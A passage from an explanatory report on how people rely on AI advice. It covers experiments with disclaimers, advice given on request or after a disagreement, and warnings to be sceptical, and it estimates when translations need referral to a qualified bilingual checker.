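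One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. For the logic questions, this table includes only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Took right advice | Took wrong advice | Implied d′ |
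|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues measured by dividing the rate of taking right advice by the rate of taking wrong advice. The disclaimer appeared on both right and wrong advice, like the randomly placed hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so it probably helped by making some people check the advice. The question contained everything they needed to do so.

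The result is also fragile, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = .04) in a study that made many comparisons without correcting for them, and it did not appear again with the jars of beans. No version significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task.

When the advice about the beans left out the answer, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They ignored harmful advice more often (43% of the time instead of 15%), but they also moved towards helpful advice less often (67% instead of 91%) and took much longer. Some probably ignored the advice because they thought using it was not worth doing the arithmetic.

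### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) varied when the AI's advice appeared. People decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time.

In one experiment, 80 people could choose when to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and, whether it was right or wrong, followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its help. The two effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not change significantly.

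In another, 77 people always saw the verdict but saw a score for how similar the faces were only if they asked for it. They mostly asked when they already doubted the verdict, and then followed it less, even when it was right. A request for more information may therefore mean that a person is unsure of their own answer or that they distrust the AI, and a developer would need to respond differently in each case.

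In the last experiment, 86 people first gave their own answer and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. The table compares this with showing the verdict from the start. All figures are shares of all decisions.

| Outcome | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
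| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | n/a | 1.92% |
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also make less use of right advice. In the last experiment, the second finding depends on which decisions are counted. People who had committed to a wrong answer often refused right advice, keeping their answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them. But refusals of right advice fell as a share of all decisions, because most people had already reached the right answer and the advice agreed with them.

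The fall in over-reliance also partly reflects how it was counted. People accepted fewer wrong verdicts that the AI showed them, but they agreed with its wrong verdicts more often overall (2.82% of decisions compared with 2.12%). In most of these cases, they had already made the same mistake on their own, so the AI gave no feedback. They could take this as confirmation, as they could with a missing underline in an essay.

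Grammar checkers already let the learner write a sentence first, and respond only if they detect an error. The learner who changed "pay" to "pays" still accepted a wrong correction, because going first helps only if people have reasons for their answer that are strong enough to keep it when contradicted. People are fairly good at comparing faces, and when the AI contradicted their answer, they switched to its verdict 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong, for a d′ of about 1.2.

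### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning is the easiest change to make to the procedure. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested one with 131 people in four experiments. Participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. They did the task alone, then repeated it on a later day with a simulated AI. Its advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then got worse in steps until more than half of it was wrong, and finally recovered.

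All participants learned that the AI was good but made mistakes. The researchers told one group to use its advice and the other to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

| Instruction | Final answer matched right advice | Final answer matched wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use the advice | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| Stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The cautious group did slightly worse overall, a result Peters and Scharlau describe as no change with a small tendency towards worse performance. The group benefited a little less from right advice, and there was no clear sign that wrong advice harmed it less. Only one of the four experiments favoured the warning.

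Participants noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust fell and did not recover, but their performance returned to its earlier level once the advice improved, so they were apparently still using it. The researchers suggest that a warning may work better if it stays on the screen, like the disclaimer in the logic task, than if people read it once at the start. Vicente and Matute's warnings also appeared only at the start, and their results varied between experiments.

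### What each remedy assumes the user can do

| Remedy | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Highlights in the translation | Enough of the language to judge and repair the marked words |
| Written explanation | A reason to believe the model that wrote it |
| Backtranslation or question-and-answer table | The ability to compare two texts in their own language, and software that does not repeat its mistakes on the way back |
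| Disclaimer or warning | Some way of checking after reading it |
| Answering before seeing advice | Reasons for the first answer |
| Advice on request | A sense of when they are likely to be wrong |

A doctor reading a scan has most of these abilities, but the sender who knows no Spanish has only one, the ability to compare two English texts. Changes to the procedure can therefore at most make the sender's guess more careful.

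A checker could adapt backtranslation for language learners by showing them, in their first language, what the corrected sentence would mean. A learner who meant that the landlord demanded cash would see that the sentence with "pays" could mean that the landlord was describing the tenant's habits, and could reject the change without knowing the rule. None of the experiments here tested this, and it would not help with corrections that don't change the meaning.

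A patient has no such shortcut. If a chatbot explains that a diagnosis fits six weeks of pain and a new medicine, the patient can confirm both facts. But the patient lacks the medical knowledge to judge whether those facts point to that disease, even if the chatbot explains it in simpler words.

### When to refer the decision to a qualified person

Users who can't check an output can still pass it to someone who can. Whether this is necessary depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how often the software is right and how well users can tell its good output from its bad. The break-even formula can combine these factors. The next table shows how accurate the software must be for senders to do more good than harm if they send the translations they approve and refer the rest. It uses the approval rates from the experiment by Ki and colleagues and again assumes that a bad translation does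 twenty times as much harm as a good one does good.

| How the sender decides | Accuracy the software needs |
|---|---|
| Sends everything | 95% |
| Uses unaided judgement | 93% |
| Error highlights | 92% |
| Backtranslation or written explanation | 90% |
| Question-and-answer table | 88% |

Below these levels, the sender should refer every message. The aids therefore only slightly widen the range of software that a person can safely use alone. If a mistake did 200 times as much harm, as it might in instructions for a child's medicine, even a sender with the table would need software that was right almost 99% of the time.

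Above these levels, the aids can still reduce a bilingual reader's work. If 95 of 100 translations were safe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, a sender with the table would refer about 18 messages to the bilingual reader, including 3 or 4 of the 5 unsafe ones, and send the rest. Without an aid, the sender would refer about 28 messages, including only 2 or 3 of the unsafe ones.

The person who receives the referral needs more than knowledge of both languages. Ki and colleagues asked five bilingual people to label the translations, then chose 20 on which the five largely agreed. On average, one in five still labelled an unsafe translation safe to share. A single bilingual reader picked at random would therefore have let through about 20% of the unsafe messages, compared with 31% for English speakers using the table. The bilingual readers were fluent members of an online panel,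 and a professional translator might miss fewer.

Checking a medical translation also requires medical knowledge. Mehandru and colleagues had three bilingual physicians rate the Chinese instructions, and even they disagreed about some of the risks and had to meet to resolve their differences. Participating physicians were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. The written translation was a reminder to take home, and the results do not show that it could replace the interpreter.

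If nobody qualified is available to check the Spanish before the message has to go, the sender can include the English original with it. A relative, a pharmacist or anyone else who reads both languages would then have a chance to catch a mistake the sender could not see.
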